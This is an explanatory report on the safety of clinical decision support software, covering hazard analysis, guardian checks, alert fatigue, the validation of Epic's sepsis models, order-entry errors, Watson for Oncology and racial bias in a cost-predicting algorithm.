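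A safety test starts from the hazard, in this case a weight in pounds being treated as kilograms. The tester enters 44 with no unit and checks that the program does not calculate a dose, then selects pounds and checks that it stores 20 kg and recommends 140 mg. An ordinary quality test would check only that the program multiplies the stored weight by 7, so an answer of 308 mg would pass.

With these tests in place, a nurse can still select the wrong unit, so the team adds a **run-time check**, which works while the system is in use. If a weight is far above the normal range for the child's age, or at least twice her last recorded weight, the program prompts staff to weigh her again.

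The **safety-case entry** brings all this together:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The program calculates a dose from a weight that is too high |
| Cause | Someone enters pounds as kilograms |
| Severity | Kidney damage or permanent hearing loss |
| Obligation | No dose until someone has confirmed the unit |
| Design | Blank unit field, visible calculation, second weighing for the most dangerous drugs |
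| Evidence | Results of the unit tests |
| Run-time check | Comparison with age and last weight |
| Remaining risk | A very small 12-year-old on her first visit |

The last row matters because 44 kg is an ordinary weight for a 12-year-old. If a child of that age weighs only 20 kg because of a long illness, and has no earlier weight on record, the run-time check will miss the mistake.

Fox and Thomson also ask for arguments that each design change is necessary or sufficient. They want users to be able to open a summary of the safety case from within the program. A doctor could then learn that the weight check does not work well for new patients, and pay more attention to their weights.

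### Guardians and their false alarms

The weight check is a simple example of what Fox and Thomson call a "guardian" function. A guardian monitors how people use the system and flags unusual or dangerous events. It may also intervene if a decision looks wrong or nobody has responded to a hazard.

They propose two other safeguards for a system in use. Suppliers can restrict access to people who have accepted the terms, to verified professionals, or to named organisations with a contract. This would keep a parent from using a hospital's dose calculator at home, but it would not stop the nurse in the example, who is an authorised user. Suppliers can also build in a "black box", like an aircraft's, that records the clinical information, the decisions and the program's internal operations. If the girl did receive 308 mg, the hospital could use the record to see who entered the 44, when and where,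 and might then trace the problem to the old scale.

Guardians can raise many false alarms because unusual patients are more common than serious errors. Suppose a check flags weights outside the normal range for a child's age, and 1% of correctly weighed children fall outside that range. Among 10,000 prescriptions, the check will then produce about 100 false alarms. If there are also five real errors and the check catches four, only about one alarm in 26 will be correct, which can lead to alert fatigue.

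For this check, the false alarms seem worth it, because 104 extra weighings take less than four hours a year. But a hospital with a hundred such checks would have more than 10,000 alarms a year. Designers can reduce the number by relying on the child's last weight where there is one, since few children over the age of two double their weight in a year. Babies double theirs within months and would need a different rule. Designers can also have the program prompt for a second weighing instead of blocking the prescription, because wrongly blocking an antibiotic could harm a child with sepsis.

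Greenberg and Ridgely (2011) point out in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* that suppliers may resist removing warnings because they fear being sued, even though too many warnings can increase a doctor's legal risk when she ignores them or turns them off. The duty of care that Fox and Thomson hoped would encourage safety could therefore also encourage excessive warnings.

Fox's group worked on a more sophisticated guardian, which Modgil and Fox describe in *A Guardian Agent Approach to Safety in Medical Multi-agent Systems*. This Guardian agent is a separate program that reasons about whether the actions of other programs are safe and exchanges arguments with them. In the weight example, it might object to 308 mg because 44 kg is unlikely for a six-year-old. The prescribing program could reply that a nurse had weighed the child twice on a metric scale, and the Guardian could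 then withdraw the objection without alerting the doctor. This might reduce false alarms considerably, but the paper presents a scenario and its theoretical problems, not results from a hospital.

### ATHENA before and after release

ATHENA advised doctors in US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics on managing high blood pressure. Its developers began their safety work by listing ways the system could cause harm. *Patient Safety in Guideline-Based Decision Support for Hypertension Management* (Goldstein, Hoffman and colleagues, 2002) lists missing data that leads to a dangerous recommendation, faulty program logic, and use on patients the system was not designed for. It also includes hazards that arise even when the advice is correct. A prompt about blood pressure could distract a doctor from a more urgent problem, and doctors might come to expect the system to warn them about everything.

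The developers also tested the medical content on its own. In Martins, Lai and colleagues (2006), *Offline Testing of the ATHENA Hypertension Decision Support System Knowledge Base*, a physician worked through 100 test cases using the guidelines and a written description of ATHENA's rules. Comparing her choices with the program's revealed nineteen discrepancies. Such discrepancies help developers locate possible errors, though they do not show whether the physician or the program was wrong.

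ATHENA's trial ran for 15 months at nine clinical sites, where 91 clinicians received its advice during 19,859 visits. Only licensed clinicians whom the researchers had enrolled could use it, and an on-screen message reminded them of the limits of computer data. *Post-fielding Surveillance of a Guideline-based Decision Support System*, by Chan, Martins and colleagues, describes how the team watched for faults. Each page of advice had a box for comments, which the researchers usually read within a week. A separate program searched ATHENA's logs for errors every day and emailed the programmers.

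Forty-four clinicians sent 835 comments, and 23 of these led the team to four faults:

| Fault | Comments |
|---|---|
| ATHENA left out drugs the patient was taking | 19 |
| A command left over from testing an update cut off part of the list of diagnoses | 2 |
| ATHENA attributed an adverse reaction to the wrong drug | 1 |
| An expired prescription appeared as current | 1 |

All four arose as data passed from the patient record to ATHENA, and testing before release had missed them. The comment box cost little and revealed faults that could have led to dangerous advice. Clinicians rarely phoned or emailed about problems, so without the box the team might have heard about very few.

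The monitoring of ATHENA probably missed some faults. Two of the known faults were each discovered through a single comment, and more than half of the clinicians never commented. A doctor can report a missing drug only if she already knows that the patient takes it, so the doctors who depend most on ATHENA are the least likely to notice its errors.

Chan and colleagues classify most of the other comments about possible errors as false alarms. In some of these, a clinician reported that ATHENA had missed an adverse drug reaction, and the researchers found no such reaction in the patient's record. The software had worked correctly, but if the clinician was right, it could still have recommended a drug that had previously harmed the patient. The remedy for this hazard is to correct the record.

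### Hazards that nobody imagined

A HAZOP team finds only the hazards its members can imagine with the help of the guide words. Nobody at ATHENA would probably have written down "a programmer will leave a test command in an update", but the team might well have written "no diagnosis reaches the program". A check for suspiciously short lists would then have caught the fault whatever its cause. Guide words help most when the team designs against the effect as well as the causes it thinks of.

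Another way to widen the search is to use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who blames most software accidents on unsafe requirements, helped to develop it. Analysts check whether each action is unsafe if someone fails to take it, takes it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. They then look for possible causes, such as the people in control not receiving the information they need. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied STPA to decision support at the Department of Veterans Affairs. One finding was that staff recorded the reason for each rule when they approved it, but nothing linked the reason to the rule once it was in use. A later programmer could therefore change a rule without knowing what hazard it was there to prevent.

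In the weight example, STPA might lead the analysts to the pharmacists who catch four of the five errors each year. If the pharmacists correct the doses without reporting the errors, the software team will never learn that the unit field is failing.

Hospital data can also show which hazards a team failed to predict. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning*, contrast "work-as-imagined", the care planners have in mind, with "work-as-done". They first used a method based on HAZOP to predict what could go wrong with beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs, in patients having chest surgery. They then used machine learning on hospital records to look for factors associated with errors, and compared these with their predictions.

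A hospital could do something similar for children's weights without machine learning, by searching its records for children whose recorded weight goes from 20 to 44 and back to 20 within a few weeks. The number of such cases would replace the invented figure of one in 2,000. The search might also reveal mistakes the team had not considered, such as weights ten times too high because of a missing decimal point. But it would only find errors that are detectable from the records, so it would miss a weight entered in pounds if that was the child's only recorded weight.

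### A learned model has no rules to read

Reviewers can read PROforma's arguments and ATHENA's rules, but the AI Clinician, Imperial College London's system for treating sepsis, has neither. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, sorts each patient into one of 750 states, and suggests doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Researchers can instead count how often it recommends something dangerous for a particular group, such as patients with high blood pressure.

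Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this with a method from the University of York called AMLAS. Using expert opinion and published research, the Imperial and York team defined four hazardous decisions. They then counted how often clinicians had made them in 984,269 data points from hospital records:

| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Clinicians made the decision |
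|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid for a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid for a patient who already has too much | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than the clinicians did. The difference was statistically significant for all but the third, which was the rarest.

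The high percentages for clinicians do not necessarily mean bad care. Those who left low blood pressure untreated tended to have patients who were less ill in other ways, and Festor and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have chosen to tolerate it. The comparison shows only that the model avoids certain actions more often than doctors do.

The researchers then retrained the model. The original version learned from a score that rewarded survival 90 days after admission to intensive care and penalised death. The new score also deducted 30 points whenever a decision met one of the four definitions of a hazardous decision. The researchers set this penalty by trial and error. In the records, the clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

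This is evidence that developers can build a safety requirement into a learned model. But a penalty can be a weak safeguard, since about one recommendation in 52 was still hazardous by the team's own definition. A guardian could do better because each hazard is defined exactly, using recorded measurements and doses. A few lines of ordinary code could hold every such recommendation until the doctor confirms it. Banning these recommendations outright would be a mistake, because doctors disagree on where low blood pressure begins, and some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high pressure.

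Festor and colleagues say that making the model safer did not harm its performance. They estimate that the value of its decisions fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Some fall was inevitable, because the new score subtracts points for hazardous decisions. For the same reason, we cannot tell from the model's two scores whether the retrained model would save more or fewer lives than the original. All three estimates come from old records of patients whose doctors never saw the model's advice.

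A change from one recommendation to the next may also be hazardous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) points out that models of this kind consider only the patient's current state when they recommend a vasopressor dose. If a small change in blood pressure moves a patient into a different state, the recommended dose could jump, even though each dose looks reasonable by itself. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), the York researchers and a hospital doctor mapped how staff would use another published sepsis model and identified sudden dose changes as a major hazard. They redesigned the model to limit these changes, tested the result, and wrote a safety case, which NHS standards in England require for health software.

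Tests on records cannot reveal a hazard that the records leave out. Counting the AI Clinician's past recommendations, for example, will not show how often they were wrong because of the unrecorded fluid loss that Habli and colleagues warned about, so someone at the bedside has to notice it. In the workflow that Jia and colleagues designed, the doctor chooses the doses, then sees the model's recommendation and makes a final decision. The workflow was meant to let researchers in later trials study how the model affects doctors' behaviour, including any automation bias. They can compare the doctor's two decisions to find out how often the recommendation changes her mind, and whether she gives way when she should not. The workflow may also protect patients when the model's advice is wrong because of something only the doctor can see, since she has already considered the patient without it.

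## What errors has decision support caused in use?

Real hospitals have had errors similar to the invented example of the child whose weight a nurse entered in pounds. Often the medical knowledge in the software was sound, and the fault was in the data it received, the screen, or how the hospital introduced the software.

### A database full of the wrong drugs

Wears and Leveson's *Safeware* retells a case from a large hospital. One Friday night, a nurse told the pharmacy that the drug cart had arrived with medicines nobody had ordered for one of the patients. The medicines matched the newly printed administration record, the list nurses work from, and that list matched the pharmacy's computer records. But it was very different from the previous day's list. Before anyone could explain the difference, wards across the hospital were reporting the same problem.

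The trouble started with a database repair earlier that day. The pharmacy software had detected a fault, and the first fix did not work properly, so staff reloaded part of the database from the latest backup tape. The system then seemed to run normally, but an unrelated problem in the database software had left the reload incomplete, and the operators had no way to see this.

A safety measure also contributed. After an earlier severe accident, the hospital had added its own dose-checking routine to the supplier's software. Programmers had to rewrite and retest it after every upgrade, so the hospital had not upgraded regularly.

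Staff sent every cart back to the pharmacy and worked out the deliveries by hand, using the previous day's printed lists and the handwritten orders in patients' charts. This kept the hospital going for 24 hours while others repaired the system. As far as anyone knows, no patient suffered serious harm. Wears and Leveson think recovery would have been much harder if ordering and dispensing had been part of the same computer system. Many hospitals have since combined them and would have no handwritten orders to work from.

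Decision support that relied on this database would have failed too. A program checking for dangerous combinations would have compared each new prescription with drugs the patient was not taking. The most useful safeguard would have been a simple comparison of each day's list with the previous day's. It would have revealed hundreds of changes with no matching orders before the carts left the pharmacy.

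### Alerts that stop appearing

The nurse could see that the drugs were wrong. When an alert stops working, there is nothing to see.

In 2016 Adam Wright, a researcher in medical informatics, and his colleagues published a study of malfunctions in decision support systems. In one case, a reminder to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, stopped working. The drug's internal code had changed in another computer system, but the reminder's rule still looked for the old code, so it no longer identified anyone as taking the drug. According to *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, Wright's group concluded that malfunctions were widespread and that hospitals' testing and monitoring were too weak to catch them before they reached users. In a survey, 93% of chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software, reported at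 least one malfunction.

The same article describes a fault at South Korea's largest acute care hospital, which had installed software to warn about or block dangerous orders for high-risk drugs. Orders above the maximum dose became rarer, but nine still got through. The researchers re-examined the program and found an error. After it was corrected, they found no more such orders. Because they were counting dangerous orders, they discovered a fault that a count of warnings would not have revealed.

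Many malfunctions come from the lists of drugs that rules depend on. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases from various health organisations, some with false alarms and some with missing alerts. A common cause was a list that included forms of a drug that do not reach the rest of the body. For example, a rule might recommend a beta-blocker after a heart attack unless the patient already takes one. If its list of beta-blockers includes the eye drops used for glaucoma, the rule will not recommend a beta-blocker to a patient who uses the drops.

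A list that is too short can be just as dangerous. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* adapts a US case report into a hypothetical example, in which a drug database has separate categories for alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs that are both. A programmer wrongly assumes that drugs in the combined category also appear in the other two, so the software recommends a beta-blocker for a patient who is already taking a drug with the same effect. In the hypothetical version, the patient dies of an overdose.

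General practices in England had a similar problem on a much larger scale. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and doctors use it to decide whether to offer a statin. In May 2016 the UK's medicines and devices regulator announced that the QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne, a widely used patient record system, had given some patients the wrong score. The fault was in SystmOne's version of the calculator, not in the published formula.

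A wrong score of this kind is hard to spot because it looks reasonable. Suppose a doctor offers statins to patients with a risk of 10% or more, and the calculator fails to recognise the code for smoking in one man's record. It might show 8% when his true risk is 12%, so the doctor doesn't offer him a statin. If he has a heart attack five years later, nobody can say whether a statin would have prevented it, because statins prevent only some heart attacks.

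### Order entry and the death rate in Pittsburgh

Order entry can cause errors even when the program and its data are correct. The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) describes an elderly patient whose potassium became dangerously high after treatment for low potassium. The doctor prescribing potassium chloride wanted to limit the amount. She may have taken the "Total Volume" field on the order screen to mean the total the patient would receive, but it meant the size of the drip bag. She also typed the limit in a comment box, but the software could not interpret the comment, and the nurse either misread it or did not read it. A second doctor, who did not know about the first order, then prescribed more. The screens had not displayed important laboratory results or the patient's medication history.

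The Institute warns against calling this user error. If the hospital blames the doctor, it will retrain her and leave the label unchanged, and the next doctor may misread it the same way.

Ross Koppel, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, looked systematically for ways that software for ordering drugs led to errors. According to Broder's news report *Study*, Koppel's team began work in 2002 at a 705-bed teaching hospital, where they held five focus groups, interviewed 32 people and surveyed 261 staff. *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (Koppel, Metlay and Cohen, 2005) identified 22 situations in which the software made errors more likely. Some arose because a patient's information was scattered over several screens, and others because the software did not fit the way staff worked. For example, doctors mistook the tablet sizes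 that the pharmacy stocked for recommended doses.

American Medical News (2005) reported that defenders of order entry replied that the software dated from the late 1960s and that Koppel had studied only one hospital, which no longer used it. This is a fair reason not to treat the 22 situations as typical, though the potassium case shows that at least one other hospital had confusing screens. A more important limitation is that the study counted opportunities for error rather than injured patients, and relied mostly on what staff told the researchers.

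In *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation of a commercially sold computerized physician order entry system*, published later the same year, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether order entry reduced deaths among children transported to their hospital, the Children's Hospital in Pittsburgh, for specialised care. The hospital had installed the system over six days. The proportion of these children who died rose from 2.8% before the installation to 6.57% afterwards, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, put the increase in risk at more than threefold, presumably after adjustment for differences between the two groups of children.

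The researchers suggested two ways the system might have done this. Doctors spent longer entering orders, which left less time for the patient. The hospital had also moved drugs from the bedside to the central pharmacy, so children waited longer for them. A delay of a few minutes matters much more for a child who arrives in shock, and may need several drugs at once, than for a patient with a routine prescription.

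But the study compared children treated before the system arrived with children treated afterwards, so it cannot separate the software's effects from those of everything else that changed. For example, the hospital moved drugs to the pharmacy as part of the same reorganisation, but a hospital could install order entry and still keep emergency drugs at the bedside. The hurried installation may also have caused harm that would have ended once staff had learned the system.

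Han and colleagues compared the 13 months before the installation with only the 5 months after it. Five months cannot cover every season, so if more very sick children arrive in some months than in others, the death rate could change even if the computer system had no effect. Statistical adjustment can account for only the differences in illness that the hospital recorded. The Pittsburgh study also had no reversal like the one at Leeds, where the doctors' results worsened again after the trial ended.

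*Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in another children's intensive care unit during the 13 months after it installed order entry. This hospital prepared standard sets of orders so that doctors could enter them quickly. It also let staff obtain drugs outside the system in an emergency and stressed that doctors and nurses still needed to talk face to face. These measures address the delays suspected in Pittsburgh.

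The second study was also a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot prove that order entry is harmless or that the precautions worked. But the two results are consistent if the danger came mainly from how Pittsburgh introduced the system. If the software itself had tripled the risk of death, a similar increase would probably have appeared at the second hospital.

### Too many warnings

*Where Does Responsibility Lie?* cites research in which clinicians disabled or ignored between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. High override rates are often treated as evidence of alert fatigue, but they can also occur when doctors judge the alerts correctly.

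Suppose a hospital writes 1,000 prescriptions, of which 20 are dangerous. It can set its software to be sensitive or strict:

| Setting | Alerts | Dangerous prescriptions among them | Alerts doctors act on | Dangerous prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 380 | 19 | 1 in 3 | About 6 |
| Strict | 56 | 14 | 4 in 5 | About 11 |

The sensitive setting flags more of the dangerous prescriptions, but only 5% of its alerts point to a real danger, so doctors get used to dismissing them. The strict setting misses six dangerous prescriptions but still stops nearly twice as many as the sensitive one, because doctors take its alerts more seriously.

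This result depends on the assumption that tired doctors override real and false alerts equally often. If they could always tell the difference, the sensitive setting would stop 19 dangerous prescriptions, and the doctors would correctly override 95% of its alerts. An override rate therefore means little without knowing which alerts the doctors overrode and what happened to the patients. Even if doctors overrode alerts indiscriminately, the sensitive setting would do better if they acted on more than about 59% of its alerts.

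Some alerts have nothing to do with medicine. *A novel method to retrieve alerts from a homegrown Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) system of an academic medical center* sorted about 1.6 million alerts at one hospital into 1,474 categories. Some told the doctor that a health insurance card was not in the reader, and these appeared on the screen in the same way as allergy warnings. The 100 most common categories produced 97% of all the alerts. A hospital with a similar pattern could eliminate a large share of its alerts by reviewing those 100 categories, while keeping most of its drug warnings.

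### Epic's sepsis model in Michigan

Setting a threshold is harder for a model that predicts illness. Epic, a US company that sells patient record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient from 0 to 100 using vital signs, laboratory results and other data in the record. Each hospital sets the minimum score that triggers an alert.

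In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

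Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It identified the other 843, so about 88% of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis.

In most of the 843 cases, clinicians gave antibiotics in good time anyway. Wong and colleagues found only 183 in which they had not and an alert might therefore have helped. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of these. Some patients also trigger alerts repeatedly. Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, told an interviewer about a man whose lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) reports that the man triggered sepsis warnings two or three times a day, and that Habib thought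 the warnings distressed the nurses, who wondered whether they were failing him.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a low threshold and had not tuned the model to the hospital, which Epic recommends doing before use. It said a higher threshold would give fewer false alarms. It also argued that flagging the 183 patients was a benefit, since clinicians might otherwise have missed them.

The point about the 183 patients is reasonable, because early treatment of sepsis can save lives. The point about the threshold is weaker. Raising it would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and the AUC would not have changed because it does not depend on the threshold. Tuning might have helped, but Epic's argument also implies that a hospital could not just switch the model on and rely on the company's published accuracy.

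### Predicting what doctors already suspected

The disagreement was partly about what counted as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on hospital billing codes and treated the time a clinician intervened as the start of the illness. Andrew Wong told MedCity News that the model had in effect learned which patients would be billed for sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria as well as billing codes.

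The first version also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so she learns little from a score that rises in response. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later study in which the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before the patients had tests or treatment for sepsis.

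*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's median warning time at the two Texas sites was zero minutes, so the alert gave no advance notice in half of the cases.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model did better in some places. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 paper, reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests. Researchers in Colorado found the model more accurate than the early warning score their hospitals already used. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. It had to be tested again in each new place, like the Leeds system in Copenhagen.

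The patients at a single hospital can also change suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the increase may partly reflect sicker patients. But nurses in a crowded ward have little time for extra alerts, even correct ones.

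### A better model with many false alarms

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals train further on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare them fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

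| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Median warning before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

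Hospitals still need to do their own tests, because a threshold that works at one may not work at another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more than the intended 40%. A high AUC does not prevent false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was so rare there that four out of five flagged patients did not develop it. To identify patients who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff must deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one, depending on the hospital.

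Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so these results exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores, so the scores could not influence treatment. The model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. With the middle definition, which was also used to train the model, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases, but only 11% of flagged patients had sepsis.

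An overall AUC can make a model look better than it is if many of the patients are easy to classify. In this study, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Under the middle definition, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. It also fell to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. That is still much better than chance, so the second version seems to give some warning independent of doctors' own suspicions.

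Neither of the 2026 studies tested whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

### How often do these errors harm patients?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often health software harms patients. Coiera's *Technology, cognition and error* (2015) describes the harm as real, widespread and sometimes fatal, but gives no rate. The survey in which 93% of chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction does not give a rate either, since a single malfunction might affect three patients or thousands, and might injure none of them.

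*Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* analysed 2,522 reports of errors in ordering drugs. The reports came from six sites, and 51.9% were related to computerized order entry, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Med ordering errors linked to CPOE use*. Common problems included wrong doses, duplicate orders and orders that never reached the right place.

A hospital where doctors enter every order on a computer will have many errors that involve the computer, including some that doctors would also have made on paper, so this finding does not mean that order entry caused half of all ordering errors. The reports were often too vague to show what caused an error, and the researchers could assign a cause to only 31% of the errors related to order entry.

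The number of reports also depends on how willing staff are to write them. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 software errors a year. If staff report 50 at one and 5 at the other, the hospital that reports more carefully will look ten times as dangerous. To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to know how many errors went unreported and how many prescriptions or patients the software handled. People are least likely to report errors they cannot see, such as a missing amiodarone reminder or a QRISK2 score that is slightly too low.

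Measuring injuries directly avoids some of these problems. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study of order entry for children in hospital. Fewer serious drug errors reached the children, but the total number of drug injuries did not fall, and neither did the rate of dosing errors, which the software had features to prevent. These are net figures, so injuries the software caused could have offset those it prevented. To separate the two, reviewers would have to judge whether each injury would have happened without the software.

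## When has decision support recommended inappropriate care?

Decision support can also recommend the wrong care when its data are correct and the program runs as designed. Fox called this risk "inappropriate practice". The medical knowledge may be weak or out of date, the developers may have trained a model to predict the wrong thing, or somebody may have paid to influence the advice. A large language model can also write a recommendation that nobody has checked against a source.

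### Watson for Oncology and its invented patients

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. In 2012 IBM arranged for doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, to train it, and by 2018 the company said 230 hospitals used it. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) drew on two internal presentations from the previous summer, in which Andrew Norden, a senior doctor at IBM's health division, described customer complaints and several unsafe recommendations.

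Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warns that the drug can cause fatal bleeding. A safety condition like PROforma's could have ruled it out.

According to the presentations, the main problem was Watson's training. IBM and the hospital had used "synthetic" (invented) patient cases, and one or two doctors for each type of cancer had trained Watson on which treatments to recommend. Watson therefore learned the preferences of a few specialists at one hospital, and those preferences sometimes differed from national guidelines. There were also few cases, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. If the right treatment for ovarian cancer depended on just seven yes-or-no facts about the patient, there would be 128 possible combinations, too many for 106 cases to cover.

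Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases. It said that training had begun with real records, but that old records show old treatments, while doctors can give an invented patient the latest one. This is a fair point, and the Leeds system shows the risk of relying on past patients. But the quality of an invented case depends on the treatment its author chooses, and according to the presentations, Watson was also slow to adapt to new research and guidelines.

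IBM had published studies showing that Watson often agreed with cancer doctors. Norden told colleagues that the design of these studies made negative findings unlikely, and that a rigorous study could embarrass the company. Even in a well-designed study, agreement is weak evidence of benefit because it doesn't measure how often Watson's advice was better than the doctor's own plan.

Watson's advice is not known to have injured any patient. STAT found no mention of harm in the documents, and Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from system testing and never reached a real patient. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) applies the hospital's statement to all the unsafe recommendations in the documents. Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed, but a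 lack of evidence of harm does not establish that.

IBM told Fortune that the report was not accurate or timely, and told STAT that it had improved the product through 11 software releases in a year, some of which added national guidelines. Watson's users were often cancer specialists, who could recognise bad advice. One doctor in Florida told IBM that his hospital could not use Watson for most cases. A less experienced doctor might have accepted more of Watson's recommendations.

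### A model that predicted costs instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as regular calls from a nurse, to patients with complicated illnesses. There are too few places for everyone, so software scores the patients. One widely used product predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

This assumption fails when some patients receive less care than others for the same illness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000 a year. Each long-term illness leads to $2,500 of care in one group of patients, but only $1,500 in another because those patients live further from a clinic or cannot take time off work.

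| Long-term illnesses | Predicted cost, first group | Predicted cost, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7,500 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $12,500 | $7,500 |
| 6 | $15,000 | $9,000 |

Patients in the first group qualify with four illnesses, but those in the second need six, even though the predictions are all accurate. If the programme instead accepted everyone with at least four illnesses, equally sick patients would have an equal chance of being accepted.

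Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found this pattern among patients at a large US hospital. The software did not use race as an input, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those whose scores automatically qualified them for extra help. The researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify.

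The researchers then trained their own models on the same data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active long-term illnesses. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer to test a model that predicted a combination of health and cost. It reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, by 84%.

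These figures show only who would be selected, so they don't tell us whether those patients' health would improve. Counting illnesses can also understate how sick a patient is if they rarely see a doctor, because some of their illnesses may be undiagnosed. It still seems a much better target than cost for a programme meant to help the sickest patients, though cost would be sensible if the programme's only purpose were to find expensive patients.

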